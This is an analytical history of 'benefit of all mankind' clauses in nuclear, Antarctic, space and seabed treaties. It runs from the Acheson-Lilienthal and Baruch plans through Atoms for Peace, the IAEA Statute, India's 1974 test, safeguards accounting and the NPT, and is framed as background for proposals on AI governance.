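# "Benefit of all mankind" clauses in nuclear, Antarctic, space and seabed law, and what they suggest for AI

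## What the clauses say and how to tell whether they restrained anyone

A benefit clause is a provision in a treaty, statute or charter under which an activity, place or technology is to serve all countries or all of humanity. Governments wrote the best-known examples during the Cold War, for atomic energy, Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed. The series began in December 1953 with President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" address to the United Nations, which was not legally binding, and ended in 1982 with the 320-article UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose these texts as models for governing AI. Whether they can serve that purpose depends on what the clauses required and whether they changed how the most powerful states behaved.

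### The four texts

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened for signature in October 1956. Twelve governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, adopted *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959). The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967, and its text appears with a short official history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The seabed articles are part of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) and are collected in the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*. "The Area" is the convention's name for the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction.

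| Text | Key words | Where they stand | Who has a duty under them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, Article II | "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world" | Operative article | The Agency |
| Antarctic Treaty | "in the interest of all mankind" | Preamble | Nobody directly; the parties' duties come in the articles |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article I | "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries"; "the province of all mankind" | Operative article | Every state that is a party |
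| UNCLOS, Articles 136, 137 and 140 | "common heritage of mankind"; "vested in mankind as a whole"; "equitable sharing" | Operative articles | The parties and the International Seabed Authority |

A treaty sets out its aims in the preamble and its obligations in the operative articles. Preambles still have some legal use, because the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) includes them in the context used to interpret a treaty's terms.

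Whether a phrase appears in a treaty's preamble or its operative text is a poor guide to its strength, however. The Antarctic phrase is only in the preamble, yet Article 1 of that treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and Article 5 bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. A breach such as building a military base would be easy to detect. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty is operative and uses the word "shall", but it doesn't specify how much benefit is owed, to whom, or by what procedure. In *The "Province" and "Heritage" of Mankind Reconsidered*, the space lawyer Gabrynowicz calls the phrase about the province of mankind declaratory, meaning that it states a general principle without rules for applying it.

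Article II of the IAEA's Statute is also operative, but it places the duty on the Agency. The Agency "shall seek to" spread the benefits of atomic energy, and shall keep its assistance out of military use "so far as it is able". Members may supply it with nuclear material in whatever quantities "they deem advisable". A country that accepts help with a project has firmer duties, since it must promise not to use the help for any military purpose and admit inspectors. Article II does not cover bombs that a member builds with its own material.

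UNCLOS goes furthest in creating institutions to carry out its clause. Article 137 vests all rights in the Area's resources in mankind, with the International Seabed Authority (ISA) acting on its behalf, and Article 140 requires the ISA to provide for sharing the proceeds. *International environmental obligations and liabilities in deep seabed mining* (Sun, 2018) counts 30 of the 59 provisions in the convention's part on the seabed as concerning the ISA.

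### How a treaty binds a state

Signing a treaty usually commits a government to little. Where the treaty requires ratification, as all four of these do, a signature confirms the text and the state's willingness to continue the process, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The state also takes on a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It consents to be bound when it ratifies, a formal act that normally follows approval at home. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Ratification can come years after signature. The U.S. Department of State lists India as having signed the Outer Space Treaty in March 1967 and ratified it in January 1982. As of late 2025, the treaty had 118 parties, and another 20 states had signed without ratifying, according to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy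 & Regulation*.

Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, and none may plead its own domestic law as an excuse. A state outside the treaty acquires no duties without its consent. That matters for the seabed, because the United States has never joined UNCLOS. There is one recognised way round the rule: a treaty provision can harden into custom, which binds outsiders as well. Sun also considers whether the shared interests of the international community could by themselves extend the seabed regime to non-parties, and calls the affirmative answer very tentative. (The Vienna Convention, where these rules stand, is younger than three of the four texts, but lawyers regard most of it as a record of older practice.)

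States can also leave. A party to the Outer Space Treaty can withdraw by giving one year's written notice. Members could quit the IAEA once its statute had been in force for five years, or whenever they were unwilling to accept an amendment. The Antarctic Treaty is harder to leave, because a party can withdraw only after an amendment has failed to enter into force, or by not ratifying one that others have accepted.

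No world police force enforces these treaties. An injured state can protest, negotiate, impose sanctions or stop meeting its own obligations. It can take a dispute over Antarctica to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute agrees. The IAEA has stronger powers. Its inspectors report a breach, its board must pass the finding to the UN Security Council, and the board can cut off assistance. But the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto in the Security Council, so each mainly had to fear the other's reaction.

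### Three different promises

A benefit clause can make up to three promises: that nobody may own the thing, that everybody may use it, and that users will share the proceeds. Phrases about mankind tend not to distinguish between these promises. Only UNCLOS makes a version of all three.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation of space or any celestial body, whether by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation. For the international seabed, UNCLOS extends the ban to companies and individuals. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves earlier territorial claims neither confirmed nor surrendered, and forbids new ones while the treaty is in force. The IAEA Statute does not ban owning nuclear material.

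Access is widest in space, which all states may explore and use without a licence from an international body. Antarctica is open to science, but expeditions must give notice and stations must be open to inspection. A state that joined the treaty after the original signatories can vote at its meetings only while it does substantial research in Antarctica. Nobody may acquire rights to minerals from the Area except under the convention's rules. The IAEA helps on request, after its board has examined the project, and charges for what it supplies.

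Only UNCLOS provides for sharing money. The Antarctic and space treaties both provide for sharing knowledge "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves a good deal of discretion to the state that holds the knowledge.

Gabrynowicz and Sun distinguish the "province of all mankind" from the "common heritage of mankind" in different ways. Gabrynowicz, following a Soviet jurist, ties "province" to activities (exploring and using space) and "heritage" to material things (the minerals). For Sun, access to space is free and first come, first served, while under common heritage an international body controls access and distributes the gains. Gabrynowicz reports that during the 1970s talks on a Moon treaty, the United States generally took both terms to mean that states may not appropriate the thing. The Soviet Union never accepted "heritage", objecting to its roots in bourgeois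 Roman law. Developing countries first read "province" as giving every nation a vested right in common resources, and then pressed for "heritage" in the negotiations on the sea.

Gabrynowicz insisted on the distinction to show American companies that they could live with the Outer Space Treaty and keep what they mined, but the wording of the two treaties does support it. The wording does not settle what "benefit" requires of a state that explores space. Töpfer (2026), in *For the Benefit of All Peoples*, was still looking for a comprehensive interpretation almost sixty years after the Outer Space Treaty was signed.

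### The rivalry behind the texts

The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany as allies until 1945. Afterwards they led opposing blocs with different political and economic systems, and each armed itself for a war with the other that never happened. The United States exploded the first atomic bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and, in October, used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch was a scientific achievement, and it also showed that Soviet warheads could reach American cities.

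Neither government could take the other's word on important matters. Early in 1957 Washington proposed international checks on the testing of space objects, but Moscow, which was about to launch its own, did not accept. The two also competed for the goodwill of countries then emerging from colonial rule, which soon made up a majority of the UN General Assembly. Language about all mankind pleased these countries and, taken alone, required little of the rivals. The accompanying promise of peaceful use, which appears in some form in all four texts, could restrict what they did.

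### Three tests

Obedience alone does not prove that a clause restrained anyone. Three questions get closer:

1. Did a state give up something that it wanted to do and was able to do?
2. Did its conduct change after it agreed?
3. Could others see a breach, and did an institution respond?

A country without rockets gives up nothing by promising to keep bombs out of orbit. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measure an agreement's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so they suggest using the situation at signature, or the trend before it, as a rough baseline. By that measure, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, the first between them to limit strategic missiles, was shallow. It froze land-based launchers at existing numbers, but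 the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those under way. Its successor allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

The difficulty in looking for a change in conduct is deciding which years to compare. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. Downs and colleagues take this as a sign that the treaty demanded little. But a government may also start early because it knows the obligation is coming, so the comparison should include the years before ratification.

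States can fail to detect a breach, or detect it and fail to respond. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s capped aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers at 33,000 tons, and two American ones were closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules more seriously and often in secret. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from acting on those it knew about. Some lawyers argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because it shrinks the expected gain. That seems right when cheating helps a state only while it stays secret, but not when the state doesn't mind being seen.

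### Why a treaty can be obeyed and change nothing

States choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to choose those they already mean to keep. Downs and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district without cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsing is useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, a high rate of compliance with a treaty is little evidence that it restrained states unless we know how much they had to change their behavior to comply.

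Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly obey treaties, with almost no enforcement, and who blamed the exceptions on vague texts, weak administrations and unexpected events. They model two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if a cheat faces two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the pay-offs they assumed, but wherever cheating is tempting, treaties that demand more need stronger punishment. They concede that the argument "fizzles" if such temptation is rare in the areas that treaties regulate.

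A treaty may attract states that already intend to comply, and it may also constrain them once they join. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested for both effects using an International Monetary Fund rule under which countries give up restrictions on current payments abroad. Beth Simmons had earlier found that accepting the rule made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. After correcting for selection, von Stein put the effect at 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that most of the gap came from other changes in the statistical model. They calculated that, within von Stein's own model, correcting for selection lowered the effect only from about 14 points to 10 in the first year after a country's last restriction.

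Their theoretical reply matters more here. Ratifying a treaty takes political effort, so mainly governments that intend to comply will do it. If circumstances later make breaking the promise attractive, a government that has staked its reputation on the treaty will try harder to resist than one that merely had the same intention. A treaty can therefore help a government keep to an intention it already had.

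Statistics of this sort need dozens of countries over many years. Two rivals and four regimes are too few, so the evidence has to come from what governments planned, tested and paid for. The reply by Simmons and Hopkins also affects when to look for a sacrifice. A state may renounce something it does not yet want or cannot yet do, then acquire the wish and the means twenty years later. If it still abstains, and its officials cite the treaty when they argue against the project, the treaty has restrained it, even though it gave up nothing when it signed.

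## Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA, 1946 to 1957

American officials drew up a plan for sharing atomic energy more than seven years before Eisenhower's speech, and it would have removed far more from national control than the IAEA Statute does. In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position for a new UN Atomic Energy Commission. The committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb. They started from the government's existing commitment to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy and promote its use "for the benefit of society".

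Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, concluded that inspection alone could not work. Much of the process of producing peaceful atomic energy requires the same materials and plants as making bombs. If each country ran its own plants and only promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to understand those plants as well as the operators did. A single diffusion plant, which separates out uranium usable in a bomb, would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a dreary job. They also expected mutual suspicion to push countries into secret programmes.

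The consultants proposed international ownership instead. A new authority would own or run every activity that produced fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Countries could still do research and run harmless reactors under licence. Cheating would be easier to recognise, because a government caught with a dangerous plant would be in breach whatever the plant's stated purpose. They thought the task manageable because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, which limited what the authority would have to control.

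The order of the steps favoured the United States. The authority would take over raw materials first, then industrial production, then explosives. The United States would release its knowledge at the same pace, sharing how to build the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first release, which other governments would need to judge the plan, could cut a year from a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme. The United States did not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the authority began work.

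### The Baruch Plan and the veto

Baruch, a financier whom Byrnes had appointed, put a tougher version to the UN commission on 14 June in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept international ownership or management, but added that the authority could impose sanctions on a country that broke the rules, and that the great powers could not veto them as they could in the Security Council. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable to the Australian prime minister, quotes Baruch: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Baruch wanted to remove the veto only for atomic energy.

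Under his timetable, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after adequate controls were working and states had renounced the weapon, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy*.

Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed the reverse order. Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) called for states to outlaw the bomb first. They would have to destroy every weapon within three months of the convention's entry into force and would turn to controls only after that, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. At the time only the United States had any to destroy. Gromyko also used the talk of benefit against the Americans, asking in a speech summarised in the press report *Soviet's Proposal* why anyone would stockpile bombs if everyone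 agreed that atomic energy should serve only the benefit of mankind. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a committee of the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that violators should be dealt with by the Security Council, where Moscow would keep its veto.

The veto was the most visible dispute, but Stalin would probably have rejected the Baruch Plan even if the United States had conceded that point. He had launched a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945. The plan would have required him to stop it, open Soviet mines and factories to an authority that the West would probably lead, and trust the United States to disarm at the end. The introduction to a collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav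 Molotov, as following the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable.

At the end of July 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing atomic information with other countries, even on industrial uses, until effective safeguards existed. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered reporting and inspection of national programmes, including its own and the American one. The United States and its allies rejected the offer because they judged the controls too weak. The UN Atomic Energy Commission finished its work in 1949, after 200 sessions without reaching an agreement.

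### The speech of 8 December 1953

*Atoms for Peace Speech* (Eisenhower, 1953) began by describing the danger of atomic weapons. The United States had set off 42 test explosions since 1945, and its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones. Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union also knew how to make atomic weapons, and other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn. Having far more weapons than an enemy would not save a country's cities from a surprise attack. Eisenhower then accepted the General Assembly's suggestion, made ten days earlier, that the powers "principally involved" in the arms race hold private talks.

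Eisenhower then said that if the military build-up could be reversed, atomic energy could become a great boon "for the benefit of all mankind".

Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers jointly contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency, "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence". The agency would store and guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". He expected the first contributions to be small and left the ratio between them to be settled in the private talks.

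The pool was supposed to disarm the rivals gradually. Fissile material was still scarce in 1953, so every kilogram given to the agency would leave less for bombs. *Looking back*, Fischer's later essay on the agency's origins, says the intended result was that neither side would have enough left for a surprise "knock-out" blow. In time, the agency would also monitor a freeze on the production of new material.

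The plan did not require inspectors at the start. The agency only had to measure the material it received, and did not need to know how much the donor had kept. Eisenhower called this a "great virtue" because it avoided the quarrels that any worldwide inspection system would cause. By then, American officials had also concluded that it was too late to verify that neither side had hidden a stock of bombs.

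The same feature was the scheme's main weakness. A delivery to the pool did not show how much material a country had kept, and a country that produced more each year than it gave away would go on arming. Equal contributions would also have weakened the Soviet Union far more than the United States. Fischer puts the American arsenal at 1,200 warheads in 1952 and the Soviet one at 50. Had each side given up the material for 25 warheads, the United States would have lost about 2 percent of its arsenal and the Soviet Union half. A ratio requiring the United States to contribute more could have dealt with this, and Eisenhower had left room for one, but the Soviet Union had little reason to part with any material while it was so far behind.

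### What Eisenhower wanted

The speech began as a plan to tell Americans how much danger they were in. In April 1952 Acheson, by then Secretary of State, appointed a panel under Oppenheimer to advise on nuclear policy. Its report, which became known as Operation Candor, warned that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy 100 key urban industrial targets. The panel wanted the president to publish American production figures for fissile material, and the two powers to limit their arsenals and bomber fleets. Eisenhower asked C. D. Jackson, his chief speech writer, to turn this into an address. Jackson's first drafts described only catastrophe, and the pool was added partly because the speech needed some hope. Eisenhower seems to have come upon the idea in September 1953, a few weeks after the Soviet Union tested what Washington believed was a hydrogen bomb.

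Propaganda was also a motive, and Eisenhower hardly concealed it. One of his four stated aims for the plan was to let all peoples see that the great powers cared more about human aspirations than about armaments. There were commercial motives too. American companies feared losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians while the McMahon Act restricted them, and a campaign to open the civilian industry to private firms was gaining support. These commercial motives explain the trade that followed the speech better than they explain the pool, because reactor companies did not need it.

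The best evidence that Eisenhower was sincere is his remark to Lewis Strauss, the new chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that his "chief concern" was to find "some new approach to the disarming of atomic energy". The Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* accepts this at face value, and Fischer also takes nuclear disarmament to have been the president's aim. Both accounts may be generous, since one comes from his presidential library and Fischer helped to negotiate the Statute and then worked for the agency until 1981. But Eisenhower made the remark privately, and it fits his memoirs, in which he wrote of "actual physical donations" to a common fund, so he probably meant it. He did not let the hope slow the production of weapons, however, and in his bleaker moments he thought the United States might have to stay armed for forty years. At about the same time his Secretary of State,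 John Foster Dulles, was announcing "massive retaliation", the policy of answering even a conventional attack on an ally with nuclear weapons.

### Molotov's objection

The Soviet government dismissed the proposal at first. It wanted all states to renounce nuclear weapons before anything else, and it had a technical objection that the Americans could not answer. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb, and a chemical plant can separate that plutonium from the used fuel. Spreading reactors would therefore also spread the means of making bombs, and a Soviet note of January 1954 argued that the programme could intensify the arms race.

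When Molotov made this point to Dulles, Dulles doubted it. Gerard Smith, an American official who later led the first strategic arms talks with Moscow, had to explain to him that Molotov was better informed. The Soviets then asked how Washington meant to stop the spread of bomb material. Smith recalled that the best reply the Americans had was that "ways could be found".

This should not have surprised them, because the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had rested on the same fact eight years earlier, and its consultants had concluded that national governments could not safely run the plants. Atoms for Peace kept the 1946 promise of benefit but dropped international ownership, which had been the safeguard. Fischer defends the choice by arguing that nobody could have stopped the technology from spreading, so the real question was whether it would spread with or without controls. This is a fair argument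 for having an agency, but a weaker one for speeding up the spread before anyone knew whether the controls would work.

### Negotiating the Statute

In March 1954 the United States gave the Soviet ambassador an outline for the agency, and in May it told Moscow that it would go ahead with or without Soviet participation. An eight-country group began work on a text in Washington in early 1955. Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal were included because they produced uranium, and the other members were the United States, Britain, France and Canada. Under their draft, a member state's only obligation to the agency was to pay its share of the costs.

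The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955 and offered the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235. In August, some 1,500 delegates attended a UN scientific conference in Geneva, where France published the method for extracting plutonium from used fuel, which had until then been secret. Strauss had predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and many governments left the conference intending to start nuclear programmes. This gave them a much stronger interest in who would run the agency and on what terms.

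India, Brazil, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union joined the drafting group in February 1956. India led the resistance to safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to keep assistance from being used for weapons. Its delegation first tried to postpone the subject until the agency was operating and could settle terms country by country. It opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in a reactor of its own, and argued that they would favour countries with their own uranium deposits. It also objected that safeguards would apply to each generation of material, from the supplied fuel to the plutonium made in it and onwards, so a country that accepted help at the start would never be free of inspectors.

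The argument continued in New York, where 82 states met in September 1956 to settle the final text. Several developing countries likened the safeguards to colonial rule. One clause required a country to deposit surplus plutonium with the agency, and Homi Bhabha, the physicist who spoke for India, complained that it would put recipients under the control of "23 gentlemen in Vienna". France and Switzerland arranged a compromise. Under the final text, a country keeps the plutonium it needs for research or for reactors it has or is building, deposits the rest, and gets it back promptly on request for the same uses.

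The objection that inspection was unfair had force, because it would fall on countries that needed help, while those that already had the bomb could leave their own plants closed. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's archival history of the agency, adds that the negotiators struggled to explain how verification would work in practice. That vagueness encouraged developing countries to see the whole idea as a way for the great powers to limit their access to nuclear technology.

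The Americans were also unsure whether effective safeguards were technically possible. Before the conference, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission found estimates that a moderate-sized chemical plant might need 40 full-time inspectors. The commission's official history, by Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl, describes promoting atomic energy and controlling it as contradictory aims, and notes that success at one tended to hurt the other. John Hall, who ran the commission's international division, considered whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace. He concluded that it should not, because withdrawal would embarrass the president and leave the market to suppliers who cared less about preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

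### What the articles provide

Article III authorizes the agency to pursue the purposes in Article II by helping with research, supplying materials, exchanging information, training scientists, setting safety standards and applying safeguards. It also sets a rule of distribution, which Article II lacks. The agency must use its resources for "the greatest possible general benefit in all areas of the world", with the needs of poor regions in mind, and may not attach political or military conditions to its assistance that conflict with the Statute.

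The safeguards in Article XII are strong on paper. The agency can examine a plant's design, demand its records, approve how a country processes used fuel, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" that matter to the project. India secured the wording that limits these rights "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement". They apply when the agency has assisted a project or when the parties to an arrangement ask for them.

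At the New York conference, Thailand added a clause, very likely at American prompting, that also allowed safeguards on any of a state's own nuclear activities if that state asked for them. Some delegates thought this naive because no sensible government would ask to be inspected. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

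Most of the power went to the Board of Governors. It approves projects, appoints inspectors and judges whether a country has cheated. The annual General Conference of all members can return the Board's budget with comments but cannot amend it. India, having lost most of the argument over safeguards, devised the formula for the Board's 23 seats:

- five for the countries most advanced in atomic technology, then the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada;
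- five for the leading country in each region without one of those, which meant Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia;
- one that Belgium and Portugal held in turn, and one for Czechoslovakia and Poland, all as uranium producers;
- one for a supplier of technical assistance, in practice a Nordic country;
- ten for members that the General Conference elected.

Nine of the twelve countries that drafted the text gave themselves seats for as long as they kept their technical lead, and the other three would hold seats every second term. The benefits were meant for the whole world, but elected members held fewer than half the votes on how to distribute them.

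The Soviet Union also had the Statute refer questions of international security to the Security Council, where it could use the veto that Baruch had tried to take away.

### From pool to broker

The planned pool of fissile material had started to shrink before the Statute existed. On 5 November 1954, with the Soviet Union still refusing to take part, the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, said that the agency might do better as a "clearing-house" for requests than as a keeper of the material, since there was no point in running down American stocks alone. After Moscow joined, the negotiators partly restored the pool. Article IX required the agency to protect its material from weather, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and to spread its depots so that no region held too much. Article VII specifies that "staff" includes guards.

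The agency never hired any. The two main powers had made their offers by the time the Statute took effect on 29 July 1957. Those offers appear below with the two powers' arsenals.

| | Warheads, 1952 | Warheads, 1960 | Uranium-235 offered to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,200 | 18,700 | 5,000 kg, plus an amount matching what others gave before July 1960 |
| Soviet Union | 50 | 1,700 | 50 kg |

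All the figures are Fischer's. Britain offered 20 kilograms. The Soviet uranium was enriched too little for use in bombs, and observers assumed that most of the American uranium would be too. Only minute quantities of the material offered ever went to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew more than fifteenfold and the Soviet one more than thirtyfold. Within ten years of the speech, highly enriched uranium was no longer scarce enough to hold back the arms race, so even a working pool would no longer have limited the number of bombs.

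The agency did not get much of the trade in peaceful material either. In 1954 Congress had relaxed the McMahon Act to allow nuclear exports, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. Many members of Congress preferred these agreements because the United States could choose the recipients and keep its material away from the Soviet Union and its allies, but the Statute required the agency to consider a request from any member. Buyers also found it simpler to deal directly with the supplier. The United States had insisted on an American, the former congressman Sterling Cole, as the agency's first Director General, and Cole complained that his own government was undercutting him.

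The agency was left with a modest role as a broker. Occasionally a country asked it to arrange a research reactor and fuel, which the manufacturer then shipped directly to the customer. Mexico and Yugoslavia later bought American power reactors through the agency, apparently because they did not want to be seen buying from a superpower. These deals could bring a reactor under safeguards, but they took nothing out of the American or Soviet stockpiles. Even for the recipients, inspection was slow to begin. The agency hired its first inspector two years after it was founded and carried out its first inspection in 1962.

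## What sharing nuclear technology led to, 1955 to 2026

Most reactors, fuel and training went abroad under agreements between two governments rather than through the IAEA. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) counts more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Many led to very little. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

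Research reactors spread much further. They are small, generate no electricity, and are used for experiments, training and making medical isotopes. From 1955 the United States offered friendly countries up to $350,000 towards the cost of one, and it opened a school for foreign reactor engineers at Argonne, near Chicago. In February 1956 Eisenhower set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for sale or lease abroad, four times the fixed amount his government later offered the IAEA. Much of the fuel supplied afterwards was highly enriched, so it could also be used in a bomb. By the early 1990s the United States had exported an estimated 17.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The Soviet Union built research reactors for its allies in eastern Europe, and for Egypt, Iraq, North Korea and Libya. Together, nearly 70 countries have built more than 800 research reactors.

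Nuclear power stations are rarer. Miller counted 31 countries with working nuclear energy programmes in 2017, and only twelve that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. The United States still regulates its larger nuclear exports through bilateral agreements. NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation* lists agreements in force with 22 countries, Taiwan, the European Atomic Energy Community and the IAEA.

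### India and the word "peaceful"

In 1955 Canada offered India a large research reactor, with a thermal power of 40 megawatts, as foreign aid. It ran on natural uranium and used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow neutrons enough for the uranium to sustain a chain reaction. This type of reactor is also one of the best for making bomb-grade plutonium. The United States sold India about 21 tons of heavy water, and the reactor, named CIRUS after the countries involved, started up in July 1960. American institutions also trained some 1,100 Indian scientists and engineers between 1955 and 1974.

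In 1956 India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and it gave the United States a similar assurance about the heavy water. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. At the time, India was resisting safeguards in the negotiations on the IAEA Statute, and it avoided them altogether in its own largest project.

By 1964 Indian engineers had finished a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, that could separate plutonium from used fuel. The CIRUS reactor could make around nine kilograms of plutonium a year. In 1970 American officials told India that they would consider an explosion using this plutonium a breach of the heavy-water contract. The next year Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, warned Indira Gandhi that a test would make Canada reconsider its help. Gandhi answered that there was no need to interpret the agreements for a hypothetical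 case. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing about six kilograms of plutonium under the Rajasthan desert.

India said it had kept its word because this was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". It could make this claim because the 1956 promises did not define "peaceful". The phrase was already in use. The United States had spent more than a decade testing nuclear explosives for digging harbours and releasing natural gas, and the Soviet Union had a larger programme of the same kind. But such explosives can also destroy a city. Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian team, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

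India's test led supplier countries to restrict nuclear exports, but the restrictions on India did not last. Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days of the test and ended it in 1976. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for sales. In 1978 the United States made exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear plants, including those the buyer had built itself, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992. However, the United States kept sending fuel to an American-built power station at Tarapur for several years after the test, and Miller notes that it waived sanctions on India when they conflicted with other foreign-policy aims. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule requiring safeguards at all plants.

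### How safeguards work

Nobody was checking what India did with CIRUS. Where safeguards do apply, they are essentially bookkeeping. A state declares all the nuclear material it holds to the IAEA and submits the design of every plant that will handle it. Inspectors visit each plant to check that it matches the design. The operator then measures all nuclear material entering or leaving the plant, and the state reports the changes. About once a year, the operator stops work, takes an inventory and closes the accounts for that period.

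Inspectors then compare the records with the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory near Vienna. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or a door. A seal saves the inspectors from measuring the same material again, though it does not prevent theft.

In the main calculation, inspectors add receipts to the opening stock, then subtract shipments and the closing stock. The remainder, called "material unaccounted for", should be close to zero. It is never exactly zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the pipes.

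The agency therefore needs a threshold, which it calls a "significant quantity". The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* quotes the definition as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspections also have to be frequent enough to give warning. The agency aims to detect a loss within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and a year for ordinary reactor fuel.

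Critics cited by the Academy argue that even a fairly unsophisticated country could design its first weapon with less than 8 kilograms of plutonium. India's device and the Nagasaki bomb, for example, each held about 6 kilograms. The agency's 8-kilogram figure allows for material lost in manufacturing, which answers part of the criticism. Measurement error at large plants is a harder problem. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 percent has an annual uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. More frequent stocktaking, cameras and continuously running instruments reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Material accounting works much better for reactors, where inspectors can count whole fuel rods.

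### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, extended safeguards from particular projects to whole countries. It distinguishes the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) from all other states.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
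|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help others to make them |
| II | All other parties | Not to acquire or make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives |
| III | All other parties, and exporters | To accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material; to export only under safeguards |
| IV | All parties | To respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy and "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange |
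| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament |

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats the promise of Atoms for Peace and makes it part of an exchange. States without the bomb agreed not to acquire it and to open their nuclear plants to inspection, and in return they expected technology and, eventually, disarmament. Article II covers other nuclear explosives as well as weapons. This closed the gap that India later used, but India was not bound by it because India, like Pakistan and Israel, did not sign the treaty.

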